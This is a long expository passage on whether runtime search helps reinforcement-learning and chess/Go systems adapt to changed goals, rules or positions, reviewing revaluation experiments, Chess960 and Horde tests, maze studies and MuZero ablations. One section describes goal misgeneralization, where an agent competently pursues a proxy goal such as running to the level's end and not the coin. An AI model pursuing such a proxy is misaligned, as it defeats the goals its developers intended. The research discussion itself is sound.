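With one step of search, the hybrid makes the same choices as the stored policy. Russek and colleagues simulated such a learner, with one step of lookahead and stored values beyond it, and it failed both kinds of revaluation. They stress that such differences are categorical, meaning that no settings let a learner of the wrong kind pass, although badly chosen settings can make a capable learner fail.

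Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to both changes, but more to new payoffs than to new links. A pure planner should have adjusted equally well to both, and a pure successor representation shouldn't have adjusted to new links at all. People seem to combine stored predictions with some planning, so a test that could only classify them as relying on habit or planning would have misdescribed them.

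### Revaluation in artificial agents

*The LoCA (Local Change Adaptation) Regret* (2020) adapted these experiments for reinforcement-learning systems. Researchers usually judged model-based systems by how quickly they learned a single task, but this also depends on how well they explore and generalize. It instead proposed measuring how quickly a system changes its policy after the task changes.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the procedure. An agent can finish at either of two places, T1 or T2. At first the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, so from most positions the agent should head for T1. Then the reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent learns about this only inside a small zone around T1, which it can't leave without finishing. To adapt, it has to change its behavior everywhere else, where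 it has seen nothing new. The experimenters stop all learning whenever they measure performance.

In a simple grid, Wan and colleagues compared three agents that learned models of their surroundings. All three did about equally well on the original task, but only one adapted when a payoff was lowered. That agent kept recomputing the values of randomly chosen states, so the effect of the lower payoff spread across the grid. Another recomputed only the value of the state it was in, so the effect never spread beyond the area where it had encountered the change. The third failed because its model's two-step predictions were based on the agent's earlier behavior.

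After the change, an agent with no model scored higher than the two model-based agents that failed. It kept walking to T1 and collected its 1 point, while they mostly moved back and forth between the two places and earned nothing. Comparing only the scores would rank it above them, even though it had not adapted to the change.

Wan and colleagues also tested two larger systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from camera images. Both adapted badly on a simulated arm with two joints. PlaNet searches over sequences of actions when it acts, while DreamerV2 uses its model in training to produce a policy and then acts from that policy. PlaNet's failure is stronger evidence against the prediction that search copes better with change, because PlaNet adapted badly despite searching at runtime. A planner can adapt only if its model and values come to reflect the change.

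### Four kinds of shift

Besides goals and dynamics, testers can change a system's starting state or the size of the problem. Each kind of change gives stored policies and planners different chances of success.

New states can be unfamiliar even when the rules and the goal stay the same, as in a chess position with pieces where self-play rarely put them. The stored policy may do well or badly, depending on how well its training generalizes to such positions. A search can still work out exactly which positions follow, but unless it reaches the end of the game, it relies on the same network to evaluate them, so it should have an advantage, but probably a modest one.

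A change in dynamics, such as the swapped links, separates a stored policy from a planner most sharply. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* makes the common point that model-free learners have to relearn their policy when the dynamics change. A planner needs only the new dynamics and enough search to overcome its outdated value estimates.

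Changing the goal is a less decisive test, because a successor representation can adapt to a new goal without planning. A stored policy can too, if it takes the goal as an input. For example, a network trained to walk to thousands of requested places may walk to a new one without looking ahead.

Larger or longer problems can even reverse the prediction. With three options at each step, there are 81 possible sequences of four steps and 531,441 of twelve, so the computation needed to search a small problem is soon far too little for a large one. A learned rule that is right at every step, such as following the left-hand wall in a simple maze, works at any size. But if a policy makes the right move only 99% of the time, its errors add up, and it gets through 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Which method suffers more depends on the problem,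 so failure on longer problems is weak evidence of whether a system plans.

### Measuring the gain from search

In a hybrid, testers can switch the search off and see what the network does alone. The gain from search is the performance with search minus the performance of the same network without it. A large gain isn't evidence about novelty, since search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero in ordinary games of Go. The relevant quantity is how much the gain changes when the situation does:

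$$\Delta = \big(S_{\text{off}} - N_{\text{off}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{on}} - N_{\text{on}}\big).$$

$S$ is the score with search and $N$ is the network's score alone, each measured off-distribution and on-distribution. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\Delta = \big(N_{\text{on}} - N_{\text{off}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}}\big),$$

which is the network's loss from the change minus the loss with search. A positive $\Delta$ means that the system kept more of its ability when it could search, as the thesis predicts. In the link-swap example, everything scores 10 before the change. Afterwards, the network alone scores 1 and two steps of search score 10, so $\Delta$ is 9. With one step of search it is 0.

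The sign of $\Delta$ can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose a network playing a fixed opponent from familiar positions wins 80% of games without search and 95% with it. From unfamiliar positions, it wins 20% without search and 40% with it. Search adds 15 percentage points in familiar positions and 20 in unfamiliar ones, so $\Delta$ is positive. In Elo points, the same gains are about 271 and 170, so $\Delta$ is negative. Both scales are valid, so testers who choose one after seeing the results can choose which sign to report. A similar problem arises when a network is already perfect on familiar problems. Search can't improve its score there, so any gain on unfamiliar problems makes $\Delta$ positive.

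The comparison must also use the same network weights in both conditions. Otherwise, the difference might come from better training or a larger model.

Both conditions should have the same information about the change, which is harder to arrange. If testers rewrite the simulator that AlphaZero searches with, the search gets the new rules and the raw network gets nothing. The network is then bound to fail, and the result shows only that it lacked the information. A fairer test would train a network on many sets of rules, include a description of the rules in its input, and then test it on sets that weren't in its training. Testers can also run the search with the old rules. In the six-state example, the hybrid needed both the new links and more than one step of search, because two steps over the old links lead to state 1, and so does one step over the new links.

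That is also why testers need several search budgets. With a single small budget, they would have concluded that search doesn't help with new links. Learned estimates can mislead a real search for much longer than one step, as with the self-driving car whose network still favored the closed road. Tamassia and Böhmer tested AlphaZero-style agents in altered mazes for this reason.

Finally, the system must not retrain on the whole task between the change and the test, though it may learn about the change itself, as the people did at states 3 and 4. Adams and Dickinson prevented retraining by having the lever deliver nothing during the test.

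Freezing a system only during the test isn't always enough, because it can retrain beforehand without any new experience. Russek and colleagues describe learners that replay remembered or simulated events during pauses and use them to update their stored values. With enough replay, such a learner can match a planner and then answer at once from memory. People may do something similar. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, 24 participants did a revaluation task, and those whose brain activity showed more replay during rest adjusted better afterwards. An artificial system that did this would work out consequences before the test rather than when it acted. To rule this out, testers have to freeze the weights and stored values as soon as the change arrives.

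### Skill at the wrong goal

A system that scores low after a change may have kept its skill and be using it to do something else. Langosco and colleagues formalized this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and distinguished it from an ordinary failure of capability. One of their agents learned a video game in which it had to run past obstacles to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

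The agent had learned to pursue a proxy that coincided with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Its skill at running and jumping carried over to the new levels, even though its score suggests a failure to generalize. That skill does not show that the agent planned, because these agents acted from a trained policy with no search program.

In a hybrid, a learned proxy could make search look useless. Suppose the value network has learned to assign high values to the right-hand end of the level. More search would then get the agent there more reliably, and its score would fall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about planners with a biased reward model, which may only pursue the wrong goal more competently if they get a better model of how the world works. So when search lowers the score, it may be working well but using bad value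 estimates.

To separate skill from goals, testers can score each run against several possible goals, recording how often the agent reaches the coin and how often it reaches the wall. They can also give the search the true reward and see whether the gain returns.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training makes goal misgeneralization less likely, but variety alone may not remove it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained in randomized environments still learned proxy goals. Agents were more robust when training concentrated on the environments where they fell furthest short of the best possible result.

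### Shifts that are not really new

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system can handle new situations when the test contained nothing new to it. In Tolman's sunburst maze, a lamp may have given the rats a familiar cue even though the maze was unfamiliar. The same mistake is possible with networks, as Yudkowsky's example of multiplication and rectangles showed. A network that has seen many tasks with swapped links may have learned how to answer that kind of task.

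The safest remedy is for testers to control the training data and leave out a whole family of situations. If they can't, they can at least search the data for near matches to the test problems, or for problems that differ from them only by a change of names or a mirror reflection.

Testers must define "off-distribution" by how the situations differ from the training data, and they must do so before looking at the scores. If they instead choose positions because the raw network blundered in them, the test becomes circular. The network's score there will be low by selection, so almost any search will seem to help. Testers would find a positive $\Delta$ even if every position came from ordinary training games.

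### Excuses that would make the thesis untestable

Each side can explain away any result that seems to count against it. If a raw network does well after a change that should have defeated it, a defender of the relocated consequentialism thesis can say that the network had stored a wider function than expected, the same excuse that weakened Millidge's prediction. An opponent can say that the network was searching internally. If a hybrid does badly, anyone who expects search to cope with novelty can blame the policy network, the value network or the learned model.

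Each of the excuses is plausible, and banning them would mean ignoring real causes. Some stored functions do generalize widely, and a network might contain a search. Wan and colleagues traced planners' failures to outdated values and to models based on the old behavior, so a planner's learned parts are sometimes the cause.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a better rule in a 1970 essay. Scientists protect a central theory with auxiliary hypotheses, extra assumptions that they can revise when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought such a revision was legitimate if it made new predictions and at least some of them came true. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but they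 never found it.

Anyone who blames a planner's failure on its learned parts should predict that repairing the faulty part will restore performance. If the repair makes no difference, that explanation fails. Testers can replace old values with correct ones, supply an exact model, or raise the search budget until the search gets past the bad estimates. In a similar grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, two agents used the same kind of model and differed only in which states' values they recomputed. That difference determined whether they adapted.

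The claim that a raw network searches internally needs evidence from inside the network, such as signs that it represents future moves and that disturbing those representations changes the move it chooses. A good score alone isn't enough, because the score is what the internal search is supposed to explain.

Someone who credits the network with a wider stored function should say where that function ends by naming a further change on which the network will fail. The original prediction about the network has failed whether the network stores a wider function or searches internally. Evidence of internal search would count more heavily against the thesis itself, because it would mean the trained system was weighing consequences when it acted.

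Before the test, both sides have to agree on which situations are in the training data, which changes to make, what information each condition gets, the scale, the search budgets, and which results would count against each side. For example, they might train a network on thousands of small tasks like the six-state one, with the links and payoffs as inputs, and withhold every task in which the paths cross as they do after a link swap. They would then freeze the network and test it on the withheld tasks, both alone and with one, two and four steps of search over the correct links. A defender of the thesis should predict that the network alone will do little better than chance and that deeper search will restore most of its score. If the network alone does as well on crossed paths as on familiar ones, the defender was wrong about that change, even if someone later offers an explanation for the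 result.

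## How do chess and Go networks play without search on unfamiliar positions?

To apply the test to a hybrid, testers need the network's score alone and its score with search, on familiar and on unfamiliar positions. Researchers have measured both many times in ordinary games. On unfamiliar positions, the chess results are mostly for networks playing alone. (The best-known Go results come from attacks on the program KataGo, which involve search as well.)

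### Playing strength in ordinary games

In 2017 tests by Silver and colleagues, five seconds of search per move added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

The gap is smaller in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured it for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method:

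| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A player that uses only the value network tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position, and chooses the move with the best evaluation. This is one step of search, although chess researchers usually call such players searchless. In the six-state task, one step of search made the same choices as a stored policy, so the label isn't badly misleading.

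The strongest searchless players now come from the Leela project. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters to copy the moves that Leela's search had favored in self-play. Its rating is 2,374 when it plays its policy's top move and 2,466 when it compares the positions after each legal move. AlphaZero reached about the same rating as the latter with 400 simulations, though the ratings come from different tournaments.

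Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then trained this network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, though they warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. They did this because the network had learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and a weaker player without search gets into different positions. A network that copies a search therefore faces a mild distribution shift when it plays without search, even in ordinary chess.

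All of these gaps come from ordinary games, so they can't show whether search helps more on unfamiliar positions. Miłosz and colleagues found that the Chessformer network solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move but only 58.0% of those with a checkmate in five. The drop on harder puzzles doesn't answer that question either, because even a long checkmate can arise in a typical game.

(Calling these networks searchless means only that no external program searches for them. There is some evidence that one of Leela's networks looks ahead internally.)

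### Chess with a shuffled back rank

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network could learn. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. During a game, the transformer scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

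This is close to runtime search, since it compares candidate moves by their predicted results. But the predictions come straight from the network, and the program never calculates the opponent's possible replies. The one exception was when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. Stockfish then checked those moves and chose one, because the network tended to switch between different ways of winning.

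The largest network, with 270 million parameters, had a blitz (fast game) rating of 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against bots. Only 14.7% of the positions in the test games had appeared in training, and most of those came from the first few moves. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network wasn't recalling memorized positions. This is convincing, but a new position from an ordinary Lichess game is still typical of the training data.

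Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, is a larger change. It keeps the pieces and goal of ordinary chess but shuffles the back rank at the start, so memorized openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, in Chess960 games on Lichess. The network had a blitz rating of 2,054 in ordinary chess, mostly against bots, but reached only 1,539 against bots in Chess960. They concluded that the shift was too great for their models.

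A drop of 515 points is large but hard to interpret, because Lichess rates Chess960 separately and the two figures come from different groups of opponents. The larger networks might also have had a smaller drop.

The main problem is that nobody tested the same network with search in Chess960, so we don't know whether search would have reduced the loss. If the network had also lost 515 points with search, search would not have helped it handle the change. Leela would suit this experiment. Testers could run its network with and without search against the same opponents, both from the same shuffled positions and in ordinary chess.

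Chess960's starting positions are probably not uneven enough to explain the drop, although a balanced position can still be difficult to play. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives Stockfish's evaluation of all 960 starting positions. White's average advantage is 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.28 in the ordinary starting position, which is in the 37th percentile.

### Following the rules on unfamiliar boards

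Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a much fuller set of tests in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Ruoss and colleagues' positions, but trained it to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. The model could output illegal moves, so they could test whether it had learned the rules.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions, about 2.5 million of 528 million, arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers therefore knew that the network had never trained on such positions, which people testing commercial models usually can't know.

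The network was tested on these boards and several other kinds. In the most extreme set, Knights and Rooks, White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone black king.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces of a type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
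| Games with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Knights and Rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network chose a legal move at least 96% of the time on every unfamiliar set except Knights and Rooks. It must have learned something general about how pieces move, because no stored list of positions could cover these boards. Its only illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay put to shield its king. Spotting a pin requires considering the board after the move, yet the network handled pins correctly in almost all of the 342 cases where one occurred.

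Other networks follow the rules less reliably. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general-purpose language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, the intermediate ones came from playing ten random moves for each side, and the unfamiliar ones had pieces scattered at random. All the models proposed illegal moves at sharply higher rates as the positions became less familiar. Without extended reasoning, they played no better on the scattered boards than if they had chosen legal moves at random.

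The amount and kind of training data probably matter a great deal. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small language models on chess positions paired with the best move, then tested them on checkmate puzzles. A model trained on puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while one trained on positions from Stockfish's games did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position in the training data, but the first model trained on 244 times as many positions as the second, so quantity might explain it.

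### Choosing good moves on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros and colleagues use the term "strategy adaptation" for the ability to choose good moves, as distinct from following the rules. By one measure, their network did well at this, finding the complete solution to 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with the removed features. With 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a difference that small could be chance, although the unfamiliar puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier.

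Puzzles are a favorable test for these networks because Lichess selects positions in which one move is clearly best. They are also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer network on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of new puzzles instead of 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. A network that still solves puzzles with three queens on the board may therefore have lost much of its ability to play a whole game from such positions.

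The network agreed with Stockfish about 30% of the time on the unfamiliar positions, compared with 56% on ordinary ones. Some of this drop may come from the measure. A player with an extra queen often has several winning moves, and it's partly luck whether the network picks the same one as Stockfish. The problem is worse in Knights and Rooks, where White's advantage is so large that many moves must win. Mészáros and colleagues count the 2% agreement there as a failure to adapt. Playing the positions to the end would be a better test, since it would show whether the network can deliver checkmate.

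The Chess960 starting positions have the opposite problem. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, but a player has at most 20 legal first moves, and only about 12 excluding the rarely played single-square pawn pushes. Picking at random from those 12 would give a top-ten move about 83% of the time.

The network's moves are better evidence. It moved a pawn to d4 or c4 in 695 of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions (72%), while Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 28%. Both are standard openings in ordinary chess, and the network seems to have carried them over with little adjustment for the pieces behind the pawns. We would expect a stored policy to behave this way when the situation changes.

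### The Chess960 tournament

Mészáros and colleagues tested the network on whole games in two tournaments, one of standard chess and one of Chess960. In each tournament, the network played 100 games against each of five versions of Stockfish, set to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. (Stockfish plays at a lower level by adding noise to its search.) The network scored 61% in standard chess, finishing third of six, and 36% in Chess960, finishing fifth.

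Its relative Elo rating went from 88 to −110, but these two numbers are on different scales. The average rating in each tournament is zero by construction, so when the network does worse, its opponents' ratings rise. A safer comparison is the network's lead over each opponent within the same tournament:

| Stockfish level | Lead in standard chess | Lead in Chess960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −117 | −350 | −233 |
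| 3 | −26 | −279 | −253 |
| 2 | +115 | −124 | −239 |
| 1 | +214 | −24 | −238 |
| 0 | +341 | +117 | −224 |

The network lost between 224 and 253 points relative to each version of Stockfish. The gap between the strongest and weakest versions of Stockfish grew only from 458 to 467 points, which suggests that a point represents about the same difference in strength in both tournaments.

This is the best evidence so far that a learned policy loses more strength on unfamiliar positions than a program that searches. The calculation has the same form as $\Delta$, the network's loss minus the loss with search. But $\Delta$ requires the same network in both conditions, and Stockfish is a different program with its own way of evaluating positions, which might suit Chess960 better than the network's does. We also don't know how much strength Stockfish lost, since the five versions could have declined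 together without changing the table.

The tournament's setup also affects how to interpret the loss. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game to vary the games. By then many pieces would have left the back rank, so the network faced a smaller distribution shift than it would have from the starting position. It also had no chance to play its habitual openings.

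The network also chose illegal moves more often in Chess960, about once in 156 moves compared with once in 1,250 in standard chess. Over 40 moves, that comes to at least one illegal choice in roughly 23% of Chess960 games and 3% of standard games. If an illegal choice loses the game, or even just the chance to play a good move, then some of the lost points reflect weaker knowledge of the rules rather than worse strategy.

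### Similar ratings on Lichess

On Lichess, where the same network played humans and bots, it seemed to lose no strength in Chess960. It was rated 1,571 in Chess960 and 1,550 in standard bullet, which is faster than blitz. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse when the pieces start in new places, because they too rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so the network's weakness shows up against it.

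This explanation is plausible. A rating measures strength relative to opponents, so if the opponents also rely on stored patterns, it can stay level while everyone plays worse. The results of Ruoss and colleagues fit this explanation, since their network's rating dropped sharply against bots, many of which probably search.

The Lichess figures are too weak to support much. The network faced very different opponents in the two games. Humans were its opponents in only 57% of its Chess960 games and 14% of its standard bullet games, and its opponents' average rating was 2,041 in Chess960 and 1,572 in bullet. The network scored 30% in Chess960, counting draws as half, which would correspond to a rating of about 1,890 if every opponent were rated 2,041. Its Chess960 rating was 1,571, so either its opponents varied widely in strength or its rating had not settled after 100 games. The network ranked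 slightly lower among Chess960 players than among bullet players, rating above 42.9% and 48.5% of them respectively.

### A game with a different goal

Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Ordinary Stockfish is programmed to play for checkmate, so it can't play a game where White has no king. They used Fairy-Stockfish instead, a version with the rules of many variants built in.

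The network received no information about the new goal and came last, well behind even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish. 96% of its moves were legal, and it won 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins for Black, but its results table shows that this is the total.) On Lichess, its rating was higher than that of only 8.4% of Horde players.

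Mészáros and colleagues see signs of adaptation in the network's wins as Black, because it captured pieces, as the new goal requires, and did better as Black than as White. However, capturing pieces also helps in ordinary chess, and the network's weights didn't change during the tournament. A policy that had learned to capture pieces whenever it was safe would win some games as Black without adapting.

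We should also expect Black to do better because of the game itself. Black won 61% of the games between versions of Fairy-Stockfish. Of the network's wins, 59% came as Black, so there is no sign that the network handled the new goal especially well.

Horde is therefore good evidence that a network can apply the rules of movement in a very different game, but not that it can work out a new strategy there. It also isn't a fair comparison of a stored policy with search, because only Fairy-Stockfish had the new goal. Ordinary Stockfish searches deeply, unlike the network, but couldn't play a single game without the right goal.

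## Do systems that search adapt when the environment or the opponent changes?

The results for chess networks playing without search test only half of the prediction. The other half is that a system keeps more of its ability in new situations if it can search. A fair test gives the search correct information about the change, so that only the learned parts are out of date. Researchers have run such tests in mazes and small games. Others have built opponents that steer Go programs into positions their networks misjudge.

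### Mazes with moved openings

Tamassia and Böhmer, who gave the example of the car and the closed road, turned it into an experiment with mazes. Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid crossed by two horizontal walls with one opening each. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. In one training maze, the first opening is on the left and the second is on the right, and the other training maze swaps them. Tamassia and Böhmer trained an AlphaZero-style agent on one maze, froze its network, and then moved one or both of the openings.

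The network's only input was the agent's coordinates, which did not show whether an opening had moved. The search had this information because it simulated moves in the altered maze. The comparison therefore favored search, but standard AlphaZero still failed in the inverted mazes, where both openings had switched sides. Its scores there stayed low even with a relatively large search budget.

Tamassia and Böhmer also tried the search with the older UCT rule, which doesn't use the policy network's priors. This helped in some of the mazes where only one opening had moved, but not in the inverted mazes, where outdated value estimates were enough to make the search fail.

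A modified planner called Extra-Deep Planning solved every maze with the same kind of frozen network, even on a small budget. So the simulator and the network together contained enough information to find the new route, but standard AlphaZero used it badly.

### How an outdated value survives a search

Simplified arithmetic shows what goes wrong. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $0.95^t$. Let $v$ be the network's value for the square in front of the old opening. This value is high because the opening was there in training and the agent could walk straight through it.

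Now the opening is closed. When the search simulates a step into it, the agent stays where it is and pays no penalty. The network evaluates the resulting square, which is the same square, and returns $v$ again. The only sign of trouble is the discount for the wasted step. After $n$ imagined bumps, the estimate is

$$0.95^{n}\,v.$$

Thirteen bumps reduce it to $0.51v$ and fourteen to $0.49v$, so it takes 14 bumps for the outdated value to fall below half.

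Even then, the agent may not leave. Suppose the new opening is seven squares along the wall. In training, each of those squares was one step further from the old opening than the last, so the network's value for the seventh is about $0.95^7 v$. Getting there takes another seven steps, so the walk looks worth about $0.95^{14}v$ from where the agent stands. Bumping into the closed opening fewer than 14 times looks better.

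A real search is slower still, because it averages the values it finds. If each simulation goes one bump deeper than the last, the average takes 30 simulations to fall below half. The agent can also waste simulations by stepping sideways and back, because AlphaZero's tree treats every sequence of moves as a separate branch. With four possible moves, there are about 268 million sequences of 14 moves, although the maze has only 64 squares.

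### What the modified planner changes

Extra-Deep Planning differs from standard AlphaZero in three ways, most importantly by blocking loops. When a simulated move leads to a square that the same path has already visited, the planner deletes that move from the tree. It therefore tries the closed opening only once from that point in the tree.

The planner also sets the exploration constant to zero, so that every simulation follows the moves with the highest values found so far. This seems backward, since a changed maze ought to call for more exploration. But exploration spreads a small budget over many short paths. A greedy search builds a few long ones, so it runs into the evidence that a route is bad sooner and can move on to the next. Setting the constant to zero also removes the policy network's priors from the selection rule. (Standard AlphaZero also did best in these mazes with the constant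 at 0 or 0.1.)

Finally, the modified planner keeps part of its search tree after each real step, whereas standard AlphaZero usually discards the whole tree. It keeps the part that begins at the agent's new position, so simulations accumulate over the journey. If several branches begin there, it keeps the deepest.

Tamassia and Böhmer then removed these changes one at a time in the inverted mazes. Restoring exploration lowered scores most at small budgets. Discarding the tree lowered them more, though a larger budget again made up for some of the loss. Allowing loops cut scores to zero or close to it at every budget.

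They also placed an agent behind a wall and let it build a tree of 512 nodes, very large for such a small maze. Without loop blocking, the simulations kept heading for the right-hand corner and never got past the wall. With loop blocking, the simulations spread out across the maze, reached the goal several times and then concentrated on the route there.

The diagnosis here led to a specific repair that worked, even without correcting the values. A defender of search needs this kind of evidence. However, loop blocking relies on the fact that returning to a square never helps in a fixed and fully visible maze. Returning might help if, for example, the agent could wait for a door to open. Tamassia and Böhmer also warn that keeping the old tree could do harm in an environment that keeps changing.

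### What search adds for MuZero

An earlier paper, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), tested the benefits of search across a wider range of tasks. It examined the components of MuZero, which searches inside a learned model, on eight tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

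The first experiments tested when search was useful. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full system 100, a version with only one step of lookahead in training reached a median of 46.7. Searching deeper during training, both to choose moves and to produce the network's training targets, raised the median to 90.3. Search at test time accounted for the rest. In a separate comparison on all the tasks except Go, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points.

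These results partly support the relocated consequentialism thesis, because on average most of the benefit of looking ahead came during training and was then available without search. But search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the system has to swing up a jointed arm. It made little difference in most of the other tasks.

More search could even lower the score. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal budget. One likely cause is that small errors in the learned model accumulate along a simulated path. Hamrick and colleagues checked this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. The extra simulations then helped in almost every task, but typically by only about 2 points. (The score on the Atari game Ms. Pacman more than doubled. The simulator, however, gave the search information that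 a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.)

The most revealing test changed the search method instead of the task. MuZero normally uses its policy network to decide which moves to examine. When Hamrick and colleagues substituted breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper, performance collapsed. This happened even with the perfect simulator, which left the value network as the only learned part in use.

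In Sokoban, five steps of breadth-first search evaluate the result of each of the five possible actions once, and the system then takes the action with the highest value. This performed much worse than following the policy network without search. Training had rarely explored the situations that follow actions to which the policy gives low probability, so the value network was often wrong about them, and a single overestimate can make the system choose a bad action. In chess, AlphaZero's value network alone played better than its policy network alone, so the severity of this kind of error varies.

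### New mazes for Minipacman

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. They then tested the agents on unseen mazes, some from the same distribution as the training mazes and some from a different one.

With the learned model, search improved the scores only slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that they fell sharply. With the real simulator, the gains were larger, and largest for agents that had trained on few mazes, as we would expect if search makes up for gaps in a learned policy. But the scores leveled off far below what an agent could achieve by training directly on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

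Search helped more when the network had seen fewer mazes, and this pattern was similar on both kinds of new maze. The thesis predicts that search should also help more when the test mazes come from a different distribution, but there was no clear sign of this.

Hamrick and colleagues give a reason to doubt that search produces generalization. A search that depends on policy and value networks will do badly in a new setting if those networks fail there, and if they generalize well, it's unclear whether the system needs to search.

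This dilemma applies to a search that relies heavily on its networks, but Tamassia and Böhmer's results on altered mazes suggest that it can be avoided. A better search succeeded there even though the value network's estimates for the new layout were badly wrong.

### Searching without the old network

A system can avoid outdated estimates by searching without them. Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, tested this in a version of tic-tac-toe with a brick on the board. They moved the brick from its training position and held a tournament between AlphaZero, plain Monte Carlo tree search and minimax. The last two use no network. Minimax works backward from the possible outcomes, assuming that both sides choose their best moves.

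Both plain searches handled the new positions better than AlphaZero did. Giving AlphaZero more simulations wasn't enough in some positions, but training it on a greater variety of brick positions steadily improved it. These results support the weaker half of the prediction, since the systems that adapted were the ones that only searched. But a hybrid can do worse than the same kind of search without a network.

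Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a search to reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. In Go, an unguided search would run out of time long before the end. The practical problem is how to guide the search with the network's knowledge without repeating all the network's errors.

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, describe this as a choice between two imperfect sources. The learned values were accurate once but are now out of date. A fresh search that uses the new rules has no such bias, but with few simulations its estimates vary a lot by chance. Their method runs the search separately and then takes a weighted average of the two:

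$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{search}}(a).$$

In the six-state task, the weight $\alpha$ on the old values can determine whether the system chooses correctly after the links swap. The old values are 10 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, while a good search returns 1 and 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, state 1 scores 3.7 and state 2 scores 7.3, so the system correctly chooses state 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the scores are 6.4 and 4.6, so it wrongly chooses state 1. AlphaZero doesn't keep old estimates separate from search results in this way, because the old estimates affect where the search looks and what it finds there.

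Pettet and colleagues report that the combination outperformed the methods they compared it with and converged faster. But the best weight depends on how much the environment has changed, which the system may not know. A 2022 version of the work, *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proposes reducing the old policy's weight as the number of simulations grows. This makes sense because more simulations make the search more reliable but don't improve the old policy.

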